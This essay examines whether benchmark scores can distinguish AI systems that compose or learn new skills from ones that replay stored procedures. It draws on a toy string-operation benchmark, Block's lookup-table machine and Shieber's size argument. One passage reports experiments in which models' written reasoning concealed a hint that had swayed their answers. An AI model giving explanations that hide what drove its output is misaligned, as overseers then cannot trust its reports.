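# Whether benchmark performance can distinguish a system that expands its capabilities across domains from one that replays a fixed repertoire

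## Replaying, composing and learning: what the question asks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a groove in a surface that served as a reference point for measuring heights. Each task in an AI benchmark typically pairs an input, such as a mathematics problem, with the desired output. The scoring rule compares the system's outputs with the desired ones and combines the results, usually into a single number. Developers quote these scores when they release a new model, and the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

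A score of 90 on a benchmark of 100 algebra problems means that a system solved 90 of them under the conditions of that test. Readers usually want to know how the system will do on other algebra problems, or on mathematics generally. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2026 paper, describes benchmarks as proxies for real-world performance, which people often treat as evidence of broader capabilities.

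A capability is a property of a system, while a score records only how the system did on one test. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as a latent (not directly observed) property that explains and predicts success across tasks. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Any test of that claim uses particular questions, which may be poorly chosen. In their example, a man says that he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the examiners show him only Yuan vases, his success supports his claim only to the extent that Yuan vases resemble Ming vases.

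Failure can also mislead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who is confused by the wording of a question and so fails a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs. A language model may similarly fail because of the prompt's format. The opposite error matters more when judging a high score. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that developers can optimise for any task precise enough to put in a benchmark, so a system may excel at the test without acquiring the capability behind it.

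### Three systems with one score

An invented example shows how much a perfect score can leave undetermined. It uses ten basic operations on a piece of text: reverse it, drop the first letter, drop the last letter, move the first letter to the end, swap the first two letters, double every letter, delete the vowels, sort the letters alphabetically, keep every second letter, and write the whole text twice. A two-step task gives a text and two operations to apply in order. "Reverse, then drop the first letter" turns *planet* into *enalp*, while the opposite order gives *tenal*. The same operation can be used twice, so there are 100 ordered pairs, and the benchmark has one task for each.

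Suppose three systems each solve all 100 tasks. The table system stores 100 separate procedures. Given "reverse, then drop the first letter", it finds the entry under that name and runs it. The entry works on any text, so the table is more than a list of memorised answers, but nothing connects the entry to the 18 others that involve reversing. The composing system stores only the ten operations and a rule for combining them: apply the first operation named, pass the result to the next, and continue until the instruction ends. The learning system has the same operations and rule, and it can also add operations that someone teaches it.

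All three systems score 100 out of 100, so they are score-equivalent on this benchmark, but they may not behave alike on every possible input. *Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) builds a general argument about AI evaluation on pairs of such systems, in which one composes its answers and the other looks them up.

Longer tasks separate the table system from the other two. With three steps there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 tasks. The table system fails them all because it has no entry for any of them, while the other two succeed by applying their rule once more. Someone would have to add 1,000 procedures to the table to cover these tasks, and another 10,000 for the four-step tasks. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gives this exponential growth as the reason learning every composite task from scratch is infeasible.

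We can now try to teach each system an eleventh operation, which replaces every letter with the next one in the alphabet. Eleven operations give 121 two-step tasks, 21 more than before. Of the new tasks, ten use the new operation before an old one, ten use it after an old one, and one uses it twice. After a single lesson, the learning system can perform all 21, along with 331 new three-step tasks. The table system stores the operation as one more entry and gains only that task. The composing system cannot add anything, so it does worse here than the table system, although it did much better on the longer tasks.

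| | Table system | Composing system | Learning system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored at the start | 100 procedures | 10 operations and a combining rule | 10 operations, a combining rule and a way to add operations |
| Two-step benchmark (100 tasks) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Three-step tasks (1,000) | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Performs the eleventh operation after a lesson | yes | no | yes |
| New two-step tasks after the lesson (21) | 0 | 0 | 21 |

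Something close to this has happened with real networks. Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, made eight basic tasks, each an arbitrary table that turns one string of three bits into another, and formed all 64 ordered pairs, in which one table is applied after the other. They trained 50,000 small recurrent networks of identical design on the basic tasks and the pairs, but withheld two of the eight possible inputs for every pair. Most of the networks mastered the pairs on the inputs they had seen, but only about 2 per cent got more than 80 per cent of the withheld inputs right. A network that chained two tables it had learned could work out those answers, whereas one that had learned the pair as a separate item had little basis for answering. The difference between the networks seemed to come from accidents of training, such as the order of the tasks.

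These networks were tiny, and their 2 per cent result doesn't indicate how the language models of 2026 would perform, but the test design is still in use. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught language models string functions and then tested them on unseen combinations and longer chains. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) starts with 21 such functions and all 441 ordered pairs, then moves on to chains of four and five. Its library leaves out functions that duplicate one another, whereas the toy benchmark ignores duplication. For example, reversing a string and deleting its vowels gives the same result in either order, but the table system still needs a separate entry for each order.

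In such experiments, a model can also have the operations but lack the rule for combining them, a case the three toy systems leave out. The model in *Select and Improve* (2026) had the individual sub-skills for a family of algebra problems, but further training by trial and reward improved its performance on chains of those sub-skills only if its earlier training had included some examples of chaining.

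### Four things "expanding" can mean

A system's repertoire is the set of tasks it can solve at a given time without further learning. Expanding its capabilities could mean solving new combinations of its existing parts, ones nobody has tried on it. The composing system does this whenever it is given a three-step task. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) divides this ability further, testing separately whether a model recombines known pieces and whether it handles sequences longer than any in its training. The three-step extension of the toy benchmark tests length, because the benchmark already contains every pair. Withholding 20 of the pairs from training would have tested recombination.

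Expanding can also mean learning, in which case it matters how long the learning lasts. A system might learn the next-letter operation from an explanation, chain it with the other ten for the rest of the session, and forget it by the next morning. The learning system in the example keeps what it has learned, so its repertoire is permanently larger. Skill-acquisition efficiency is a separate property that describes how much teaching the system needed.

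In the most demanding sense, expanding capabilities means inventing new basic concepts. The ten original operations only rearrange, delete or repeat letters already in the text, so no chain of them can turn *cat* into *dbu*. A system that came up with the next-letter operation without a teacher would have gone beyond anything it could do by combining the operations it had. The learning system did not do this, because it was taught the operation. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, makes a similar distinction between compositional generalisation, which integrates separate skills, and transformative generalisation, which requires a qualitatively new strategy.

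A domain is a family of tasks that share content and methods, such as algebra or contract law. The toy tasks all lie in one domain, so they do not show a system expanding across domains. The operations are also unusually easy to chain, because each takes in text and returns text. Suppose the eleventh operation counted the letters and returned a number that the other ten could not accept. It could then follow any of the other ten but not precede them, so the learning system would gain ten two-step tasks instead of 21. Something learned in one domain may make even fewer new tasks possible in another.

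"Fixed repertoire" fits the table system best, because it has a finite list of tasks and solves each by running what somebody stored for it. Whether the phrase also fits the composing system is less clear. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) contrasts reusable parts and rules with "stored whole solutions". It defines open-endedness through the closure of the parts, the set of everything the rules can build from them. The closure of ten operations under unlimited chaining is infinite, so on this view the composing system has some claim to be open-ended, though the definition also requires solutions across different worlds and this system has only text. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) would give it less credit. It distinguishes covering many tasks from adapting without human retuning and from being able to change one's own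 structure, and argues that scale has given large models the coverage but left their structure rigid.

Both descriptions are accurate. The composing system's repertoire is unlimited, but it is also fixed, because nothing that happens to the system will ever add to it. The system is not replaying, since nobody stored the solutions to the 1,000 three-step tasks, but it is not learning either. It therefore fits neither side of a simple choice between expanding and replaying, and anyone who claims that a test detects expansion has to specify which sense of expansion it measures.

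### Where a language model belongs

A language model takes in text and computes a score for each possible next word or word fragment. The computation depends on the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that developers set during training and usually freeze before release. Whether the frozen weights work more like a table or more like operations with a rule for combining them is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between domains.

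A model can also learn from its context, the text it can take in at one time. A long context has room for instructions, worked examples or a whole manual. If a user explains the next-letter operation there and the model then chains it with reversing and sorting, the model has learned within the session, although its weights have not changed. Without some added memory, the gain ends with the session. An agent built on a frozen model may resolve a difficult request today and start "from zero" when the same request comes back tomorrow, as *Learning on the Job* (2026) puts it.

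The same paper describes a remedy: a system that turns each episode into plain-language rules, saves them in an external memory, and retrieves them for later tasks. With two different models, success rates rose as the memory filled but stayed flat without it, so the lasting improvement belonged to the model and memory together. Each model also did better when it read the memory the other had built, so at least part of what the agents had learned was in the memory and could be transferred to a different model.

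Tools raise the same difficulty about where the system ends. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, use "tool" to mean a function that an agent can call, for instance to fetch data from an outside source. A tool that performs the next-letter operation would give a model the eleventh operation without any learning. An agent can also build its own tools. Momennejad and Raileanu discuss Voyager, which uses language models to write skills as programs and keeps them in a library for later use. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core function, including its weights and architecture, and count everything around it as background conditions. On that view, Voyager's model stays the same while its library grows. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, likewise list tools, settings and computing budget as the operational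 context of an evaluation, separate from the identity of the system.

So a model's name is not enough to tell which toy system it resembles. Between training runs, the weights alone are at most a composing system. With a context, they can learn for a session, and with a memory or library they can write to, the combined system can keep what it learns. It is less clear how far this goes in practice. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* still lists long-term continual learning among the things AI systems cannot do, and suggests that a shortage of good benchmarks for it may be part of the reason.

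### Tasks nobody has tested

If people used a system only on the tasks in its benchmark, the difference between the three toy systems would not matter in practice. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) formalize this point in *On the Measure of a Model*. They write f(t) for a model's performance on a task t, on a scale from 0 to 1. A benchmark score aggregates f(t) over a fixed subset of tasks. They define generality as the expected value of f(t) when t comes from the whole task environment, with each task weighted by its probability. If the toy environment consists of all 1,100 two-step and three-step tasks, equally likely, the composing and learning systems have a generality of 1 and the table system has a generality of 100/1,100, or about 0.09, although all three have perfect benchmark scores.

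Real systems regularly face tasks that no benchmark contained, some of them dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that performance depends heavily on the test examples and the prompt, which makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a given harmful task. The difficulty depends on the kind of system. An inspector could in principle read every entry in a table system and rule out any task that is missing. For a composing system, the inspector has to consider everything the known operations can build, including combinations nobody has thought to request. A learning system's limits can change after the inspection if someone teaches it a new operation.

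## The argument that equal scores can hide different systems

The three toy systems earn the same score in different ways, and several authors have built a general objection to AI evaluation on cases like theirs. Step by step, it runs:

1. Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.
2. Those mechanisms differ in ways that matter for whether a system has a general capability.
3. A benchmark records only outputs.
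4. So a benchmark score cannot show which mechanism a system has.

The toy systems establish the first premise for one small benchmark. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) discusses an old puzzle that illustrates the second. The task is to decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. A computer could try every arrangement, which is a lot of work, since there are over 12 million ways to cover even the full board. It could also use the fact that a domino always covers one square of each colour. The missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and the dominoes cannot cover them all. Both methods give the answer "no", but a larger board would require a new search, whereas the colouring argument applies to it immediately.

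Konigsberg formalizes the argument by defining M as the set of mechanisms that could produce outputs on a benchmark, and M(o) as the subset that could produce a particular output o. The evaluator sees o, but not which member of M(o) produced it. If o is the correct answer to a mathematics problem, M(o) includes mechanisms that break the problem into parts and apply a principle to each, mechanisms that recall a nearly identical problem from training, and mechanisms that exploit surface features such as the format of a multiple-choice question. It also includes hybrids that nobody can yet describe well.

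Konigsberg thinks asking the system to explain itself does not solve this problem, because the explanation is another output. He cites experiments in which Turpin and colleagues added a misleading hint to questions, such as a professor's suggestion that a certain option was right. The hint influenced the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention it.

Konigsberg's discussion of transfer comes close to the contrast between expansion and replay. He writes that a system that can use what it has learned on related problems in a new domain has acquired "something like a capability", while one that cannot has memorised "something like a script". This separates systems that can reuse their parts from those that cannot, but it does not separate the composing system from the learning system.

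### The parallel with behaviourism

Konigsberg traces the reliance on outputs to Alan Turing, who in 1950 replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a judge, conversing in writing, can tell a machine from a person. Konigsberg thinks this change, which most commentators treat as a practical simplification, also committed the field to accepting behaviour alone as evidence of intelligence. The commitment did little harm while each program did only one task. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, its engineers described it as a chess-playing machine and claimed no more. Language models take tests in mathematics, law and medicine, so it is tempting to treat their combined results as a measure of general intelligence.

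Academic psychology once worked under a similar rule. In 1913 John B. Watson argued that psychologists should study only observable behaviour, and for about half a century behaviourists recorded which responses followed which stimuli without theorising about what happened in between. They found regularities, but they could not explain how children produce sentences they have never heard. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a picture of an imaginary creature called a "wug", then a picture of two. The children called them "wugs", a plural they could not have heard before, so they were applying a rule for forming plurals.

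In 1971, Shepard and Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same three-dimensional object in different orientations. People took about one second longer for every 60 degrees of rotation between the drawings, as if they were turning one of the objects in their minds. A record of right and wrong answers would not have shown this pattern. Experiments like this led psychologists to accept theories about inner processes, as long as several kinds of evidence supported them.

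Konigsberg wants AI researchers to make the same change. A report that a model scored 86 per cent on a language test would then be a claim only about performance. A researcher who also claimed that the model understands language would need evidence about how it arrives at its answers, and would have to say what finding would disprove the claim.

### Other explanations for a score

Roitblat argues that people who infer general intelligence from test results commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent. They reason that a system with general intelligence will pass the test, so a system that passed must have general intelligence. The conclusion does not follow, because something else may have caused the system to pass. He compares this to an empty cookie jar, which does not show who took the cookies.

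Roitblat's main example is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet designed to test abstraction and reasoning. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. Roitblat imagines a developer who generates all the grid patterns that fit the puzzles' constraints and has people label each one with the transformations it could illustrate. A model trained on those labels might score well even though the labellers had done the abstraction.

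Roitblat doesn't show that any developer has done this, and he doesn't need to, since the possibility alone makes the deduction invalid. But almost every inference from an effect to its cause is deductively invalid for the same reason. A doctor who diagnoses an infection from a fever would commit the same fallacy if she presented the diagnosis as a logical proof. She needs to know how likely the other causes of fever are, and a judgement about an ARC score likewise depends on how likely Roitblat's scenario is.

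Low scores can mislead too. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, point out that nobody considers a competent adult unintelligent for failing questions on a subject she has never encountered. They argue that a benchmark score depends on both capacity and exposure, and that the two can't be separated using the score alone. If nobody had taught the learning system to sort letters, it would score 81 against the table system's 100, because sorting appears in 19 of the 100 two-step tasks. A buyer comparing the scores would choose the table system, although the learning system would also score 100 after one lesson in sorting.

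Subasioglu and Subasioglu regard this as a flaw in any assessment based on what a system can currently do, and they propose judging systems by their internal organisation instead. Alternatively, an evaluator could teach both systems material that is new to them and then test them on it. Both would then have had the same exposure to the material, although it can be hard to establish that something is new to a language model.

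### Kalaitzidis's audit of learning tests

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, turns the argument into a procedure for checking a benchmark before anyone relies on it. The auditor states the capability that a developer claims, identifies the theory of the capability that the claim relies on, and then works out what that theory requires of the system and its environment. In the final step, the discriminative validity test, the auditor checks whether the benchmark could distinguish a system with the required mechanism from one that succeeds in some other way. A benchmark fails if a system without the mechanism can pass it, or if it cannot single out a system that has the mechanism. The two-step benchmark fails as a test of composing because the table system gets full marks.

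Kalaitzidis names five ways for a benchmark to fail.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Proxy substitution | The benchmark measures success on a stand-in task, which a system can achieve by exploiting regularities in that task. |
| Architectural indistinguishability | Some designs cannot contain the mechanism at all, but a measure of outcomes does not register its absence. |
| Context blindness | The setting never changes, so general competence and competence at this one task look the same. |
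| Criterion leakage | A system matches a human figure, such as learning speed, by a different route from the human one. |
| Approximation ceiling | Every test condition lies within the range the system was built for, so failures outside that range never appear. |

The categories overlap. For instance, proxy substitution and criterion leakage both describe a system that reaches the required score by an unintended route. The two-step benchmark has an approximation ceiling because the table system starts to fail on tasks with three steps, and the benchmark has no tasks that long.

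Kalaitzidis also thinks the damage accumulates. Researchers take a score as evidence of a capability, developers optimise for the score, and over time the field comes to understand the capability as whatever the benchmark measures. Goodhart's law, in its familiar form, describes a measure that stops tracking a fixed target once people aim at the measure. In the "evaluation trap", the target changes too. He supports this account with argument rather than data.

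In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" after release, because human experts choose the data and design the training. The researchers propose an architecture with three parts: System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M decides when to use each. They expect benchmarks for specific tasks to become less informative as agents become more general, so they suggest measuring learning directly.

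Some of their proposed tests examine one part at a time. These would measure how few examples System A needs to generalise in perception, how quickly System B adapts to a task with rare rewards, and how efficiently System M switches between ways of learning as its environment changes. Other tests would compare the whole agent with people, for example by counting the trials it needs to learn a new video game or the hours of exposure it needs to acquire a language to a child's level.

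These tests differ greatly from a fixed list of questions, but Kalaitzidis finds that they fail too. A count of trials measures how soon an agent reaches a certain level of play, and an agent whose training prepared it for similar games might need as few trials as one that corrects its behaviour through live feedback. A count of hours of exposure does not distinguish a learner who takes part in a culture from a program that picks up statistical regularities. Neither count would show whether System M could revise its own switching rules, which in the proposal are fixed for the agent's lifetime.

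Part of this criticism depends on theories that Kalaitzidis brings to the audit. He takes some requirements from cybernetics, which explains learning as the correction of errors through feedback, and from Gibson's account of perception as active exploration. He takes others from Lave and Vygotsky, who tied competence to social settings and shared tools. Dupoux and colleagues cite Vygotsky in a short foreword about the shortcomings of language models, which doesn't obviously commit them to his theory. Kalaitzidis grants that these traditions, taken seriously, cast doubt on the idea of a competence that one agent can carry from setting to setting. A developer who only wants agents that learn new games quickly could reply that the number of trials measures how quickly they learn.

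Counting lessons would also separate the three toy systems. The learning system needs one lesson to master the next-letter operation and the 21 two-step tasks that use it. The table system needs 22, one for each new entry, and the composing system never masters them. The count would mislead if someone had stored the 22 entries in the table beforehand, because the table system would then need no lessons and would look like the fastest learner.

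The first of Kalaitzidis's five conditions for a valid test of autonomous learning guards against this. An evaluator should:

- include conditions that earlier training could not have covered, and look for improvement under them;
- interrupt the feedback the system receives, and check that its learning suffers;
- change the task, the environment and the social setting in ways the system could not have predicted from training;
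- compare its choices of data and learning mode with those of a system that people control from outside;
- push it beyond the range it was designed for, where failure after success within that range would point to a mere approximation of the capability.

He suggests using large open-ended video games for this, since evaluators can change the rules and measure human players for comparison. He also warns that a game can become another target for developers to optimise. Experiments would have to show whether the proposed conditions work. He says researchers should reject his method if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions equally well.

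An evaluator could check most of these conditions from outside by changing the system's inputs and observing its behavior. Kalaitzidis objects to tests that record only outcomes. His proposed replacements also record outcomes, but under conditions chosen so that different mechanisms should produce different results.

### Whether performance is enough

Some researchers reject the second premise and hold that performance is enough to decide the question, whatever the mechanism. In February 2026 Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, from philosophy and computer science, argued in a Comment in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. Their central comparison, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is with how people infer understanding in one another from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside one another's heads. They argue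 that no single test is definitive but the evidence accumulates, and they apply the same standard to machines.

In the University of California's account of the Comment, Johnson lists three tiers of evidence. The lowest covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The Comment credits frontier language models with the first two tiers. Subasioglu and Subasioglu note that the Comment concedes that nobody has a detailed account of how these abilities emerged, but still holds that performance should decide the question.

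The Comment also answers the complaint that language models need far more data than children do. It argues that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. The two do play chess equally well, but someone choosing one of them to learn an unfamiliar game by next month would want to know who had learned faster. The second premise therefore depends on what people want from the score. Two players or systems of equal skill are interchangeable for a task that the test covers, but how they acquired the skill can matter a great deal for a task that it doesn't cover.

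In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that similar behaviour can come from quite different processes. They cite a 1964 experiment in which Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen, but this does not show that they could reason flexibly outside that task.

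Their other example compares how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a verdict, while the models tended to give a confident one.

This is good behavioural evidence that the models were not judging as people do. The researchers found the difference by looking at uncertain cases separately and by considering confidence as well as the final rating. Much of the rest of the reply also concerns performance. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point to models that became unstable when medical test conditions changed slightly, and to the small share of firms reporting meaningful returns from AI. On these points, their disagreement with the Comment is more about how broad and reliable a system's performance has to be than about whether performance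 counts. Part of the reply is also out of date. It discounted AI proofs of open Erdős problems as rapid recombination of known techniques, but AI systems have since proved much more important conjectures.

In the discussion below the Daily Nous report, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a more basic objection to the comparison with human beings. He argued that people who judge another person's intelligence already know that a human brain produced the behaviour, and that this is relevant evidence rather than bias. A shopper can usually recognise fruit in a grocery shop at a glance, but a glance would not be enough if the shopper knew that people had been making convincing imitations. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, similarly calls the symmetry between human minds and language models fictitious.

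The same test score can support different conclusions about a person and a machine. A student who does well on the SAT, an American college admissions test, can have memorised only a small part of the existing practice material. Roitblat observes that a language model has had access to far more of it than a student could memorise. Memorisation is therefore a more serious alternative explanation for the model's score than for the student's.

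### A strong and a weak reading

The third premise is true of an ordinary benchmark, but the conclusion has a weak and a strong reading. The weak one is that an evaluator cannot tell from this fixed score which mechanism produced it. The strong one is that she could never tell from behaviour at all, however much she collected and however well she varied the tasks.

Parts of Konigsberg's paper support the strong reading. He writes that better benchmarks cannot remove the limitation, since it affects any evaluation that observes only inputs and outputs. Yet his main evidence comes from such an evaluation. He cites Shi and colleagues (2023), who added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems. A problem about the price of apples, for example, might also mention some books on a shelf. The correct answers stayed the same, but the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and other models of that time fell,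 in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. Konigsberg takes the drop as a sign of memorisation and says the researchers found it by going beyond the behavioural framework.

The researchers gave the models text and marked the answers, as in any benchmark, and then compared the results for two versions of each problem. This comparison adds to the original score, but it is still evidence from behaviour. Konigsberg also overstates the finding when he calls it inconsistent with genuine reasoning. A system that combined operations correctly could still fail if it wrongly assumed that every number in a problem belonged in the calculation. The experiment makes it less likely that those models used pure, robust reasoning, but it does not show that they had memorised their answers.

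The history of psychology also supports the weak reading. Berko listened to what children said about an invented word, and Shepard and Metzler timed people's answers. Both experiments observed only behaviour, but each ruled out explanations that simpler observations had left open. Konigsberg accepts this method and calls the results indirect evidence about process. They count as behavioural evidence about process under the definition used here, which includes how outputs change when inputs vary.

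His formal definition leads to the same conclusion. M(o) is the set of mechanisms that could produce an output o. When an evaluator has many outputs, the remaining candidates are the mechanisms that belong to M(o) for every output. Each additional result can shrink this set but never enlarge it. A well-chosen new task may rule out many mechanisms even when more tasks of the same kind would rule out none.

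Choosing such a task requires predicting what each mechanism would do, and that is easy to get wrong. Konigsberg suggests comparing problems that have a familiar structure and new content with problems that have a new structure and familiar content. He expects a system that composes to do well with new content and struggle with new structure, and a memoriser to show the opposite pattern. But the toy table system handles new content perfectly, because each of its procedures works on any text, and it fails when the structure changes from two steps to three. The toy composing system handles both changes. Konigsberg's prediction might hold for a system that had memorised individual answers, but a system can also memorise procedures, and the test has to account for which it has memorised.

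A better defence of the strong reading is Ned Block's imaginary lookup table, which stores a suitable reply to every possible input and so behaves correctly without any intelligence. But explanations that fit all the evidence can still differ in how likely they are.

### Behaviour as ordinary evidence

Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, uses probability theory to defend inferences from behaviour. His target is a rule of thumb that he finds among critics of language models, who worry that people see minds everywhere. According to the rule, success on a behavioural test is no evidence of a cognitive capability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the system could have it. Let H be the hypothesis that a system has the capability, E the event that it passes the test, and A the presence of some theoretically important feature, such as the right kind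 of internal representation. Rushing expresses the rule as four conditions:

- Pr(H | E) = Pr(H). A pass by itself changes nothing.
- Pr(H | E, A) > Pr(H | A). If the feature is present, a pass supports the capability.
- Pr(H | not E, not A) < Pr(H | not A). If the feature is absent, a failure counts against the capability.
- Pr(H | E, A) > Pr(H | E). After a pass, finding the feature supports the capability further.

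He proves that anyone who accepts all four must also accept that Pr(A | not E) > Pr(A | E). Failing the test would then be a better sign of the feature than passing it. A rubbish bin's failure to answer questions would count as evidence that it has the representations needed for language.

In the proof, the first condition makes H equally probable after a pass and after a failure. But the second and third conditions imply that H is more probable after a pass than after a failure, whether or not the feature is present. The overall probabilities can be equal only if the feature, which favours H, is less common among systems that pass than among those that fail.

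Suppose, for example, that after a pass the probability of H is 0.9 for a system with the feature and 0.3 for one without it, and that after a failure these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. If 20 per cent of the systems that pass have the feature, the overall probability of H after a pass is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. For the overall probability to be the same after a failure, 80 per cent of the systems that fail must have the feature, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

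Critics might instead claim that a pass is very weak evidence for H. Rushing answers that if a pass raises the probability of H by a small amount ε, then Pr(H | E) − Pr(H | not E) = ε / Pr(not E). When failure is a real possibility, this difference is close to zero, and in most cases the absurd result returns. Critics can avoid it if failure is extremely unlikely, but Rushing finds this implausible because it would make sophisticated behaviour commonplace. On a particular benchmark, however, failure may be that unlikely. If every system an evaluator seriously considers would pass, she learns very little from a pass.

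Rushing advises considering the different ways a system might have produced the behaviour, how plausible each is, and what each implies about the capability. Surprising behaviour should change people's views of the causal theories as well as of the system. How a model was trained matters here, because developers often train models to give answers that human raters prefer, and raters prefer answers that look thoughtful. Konigsberg complains that this makes the evaluation circular. In Rushing's terms, the training makes thoughtful-looking answers more likely whether or not the model reasons well, so such answers are weaker evidence of reasoning.

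The toy systems show how far Rushing and Konigsberg can both be right. Suppose an unknown system is equally likely to be any of four systems: the table system, the composing system, the learning system, or one that fails every task. The probability that it can combine operations is 1/2. A perfect score on the two-step benchmark eliminates the system that fails every task and raises the probability to 2/3, so the score is evidence of composition. Further two-step tasks add no evidence, because all three remaining systems would pass them. A single correct answer to a three-step task eliminates the table system and raises the probability to 1.

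That certainty depends on the short list of candidates. If the list also includes a larger table with procedures for all 1,100 two-step and three-step tasks, the probability starts at 2/5, rises to 1/2 after the two-step benchmark, and reaches only 2/3 after the three-step task. An evaluator who knew that the system could store at most 200 procedures could rule out the larger table without another test.

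## What a finite test can and cannot rule out

A large enough lookup table could pass any fixed benchmark. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes an extreme case, a machine with a stored reply to everything anyone could say to it in an hour.

### Block's conversation machine

Block imagines a machine built for Turing's test of written conversation. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a large team of programmers could list them all and keep those in which one side's contributions are sensible throughout. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The programmers could give the machine a consistent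 personality by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.

The machine always has a sensible reply, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it with a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and uses each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant games are not evidence that he is brilliant.

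Block was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs. A single counterexample refutes a definition, even if nobody could ever build it. So if the machine is unintelligent, sensible behaviour on every possible input does not guarantee intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this.

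The machine would also pass tests of learning. If the judge explains the next-letter operation halfway through the hour, the table includes conversations in which the machine then applies it correctly and chains it with other operations. Until the hour ends and the table runs out, the machine would behave like a system that had really learned the operation.

Konigsberg cites Block's machine to support his claim that no behavioural test can distinguish reasoning from table lookup. The claim is true if the table has an entry for every test anyone could give. Whether a real system could hold such a table depends on the table's size.

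### The reply from size

Block considered the objection that the table would be too large to build. He cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's test might take 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. He added that if matter is infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, the whole table could fit inside a head there.

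The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that a machine could in principle pass a conversational test by replaying memorised replies. He notes in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006) that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already made this point in 1956. But he argues that physics limits such machines so severely that a short conversation would expose one. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) takes 10^200 bits as a generous upper limit on the information the universe can hold. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so a table of that size is full once conversations carry about log₂(10^200), or roughly 670, bits. English carries about one bit per character, because most letters are easy to predict from the ones before, so the limit is about 670 characters or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to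 say.

The result hardly depends on the estimate of the universe's capacity. If that capacity were 10^1200 bits, the limit would rise only to about 800 words. Shieber also rejects Block's suggestion about divisible matter, since the physical limit on information holds however finely matter divides. *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines* (Shieber, 2014) also accounts for the time information takes to travel. Shieber's summary, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), puts the longest test a memorizing machine could pass at a few seconds.

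A language model is far too small to store a separate reply to every possible 20-word input. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^20 = 10^80 such inputs. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so even at one bit per reply it could store replies to fewer than one input in 10^66. Cutting the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English, as Block suggests, would still leave about 4 × 10^58 inputs.

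Most of these inputs are gibberish, and a table could leave them out. If only Block's 10^15 sentences make sense, a table with one bit for each would need about 60 times the model's storage, which a bigger computer could provide. But there are 10^30 possible sequences of two such sentences, and no computer could hold a table for those. A system could therefore be using a complete table for short inputs from a narrow range, but almost certainly not for ordinary conversation.

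### What the size argument leaves open

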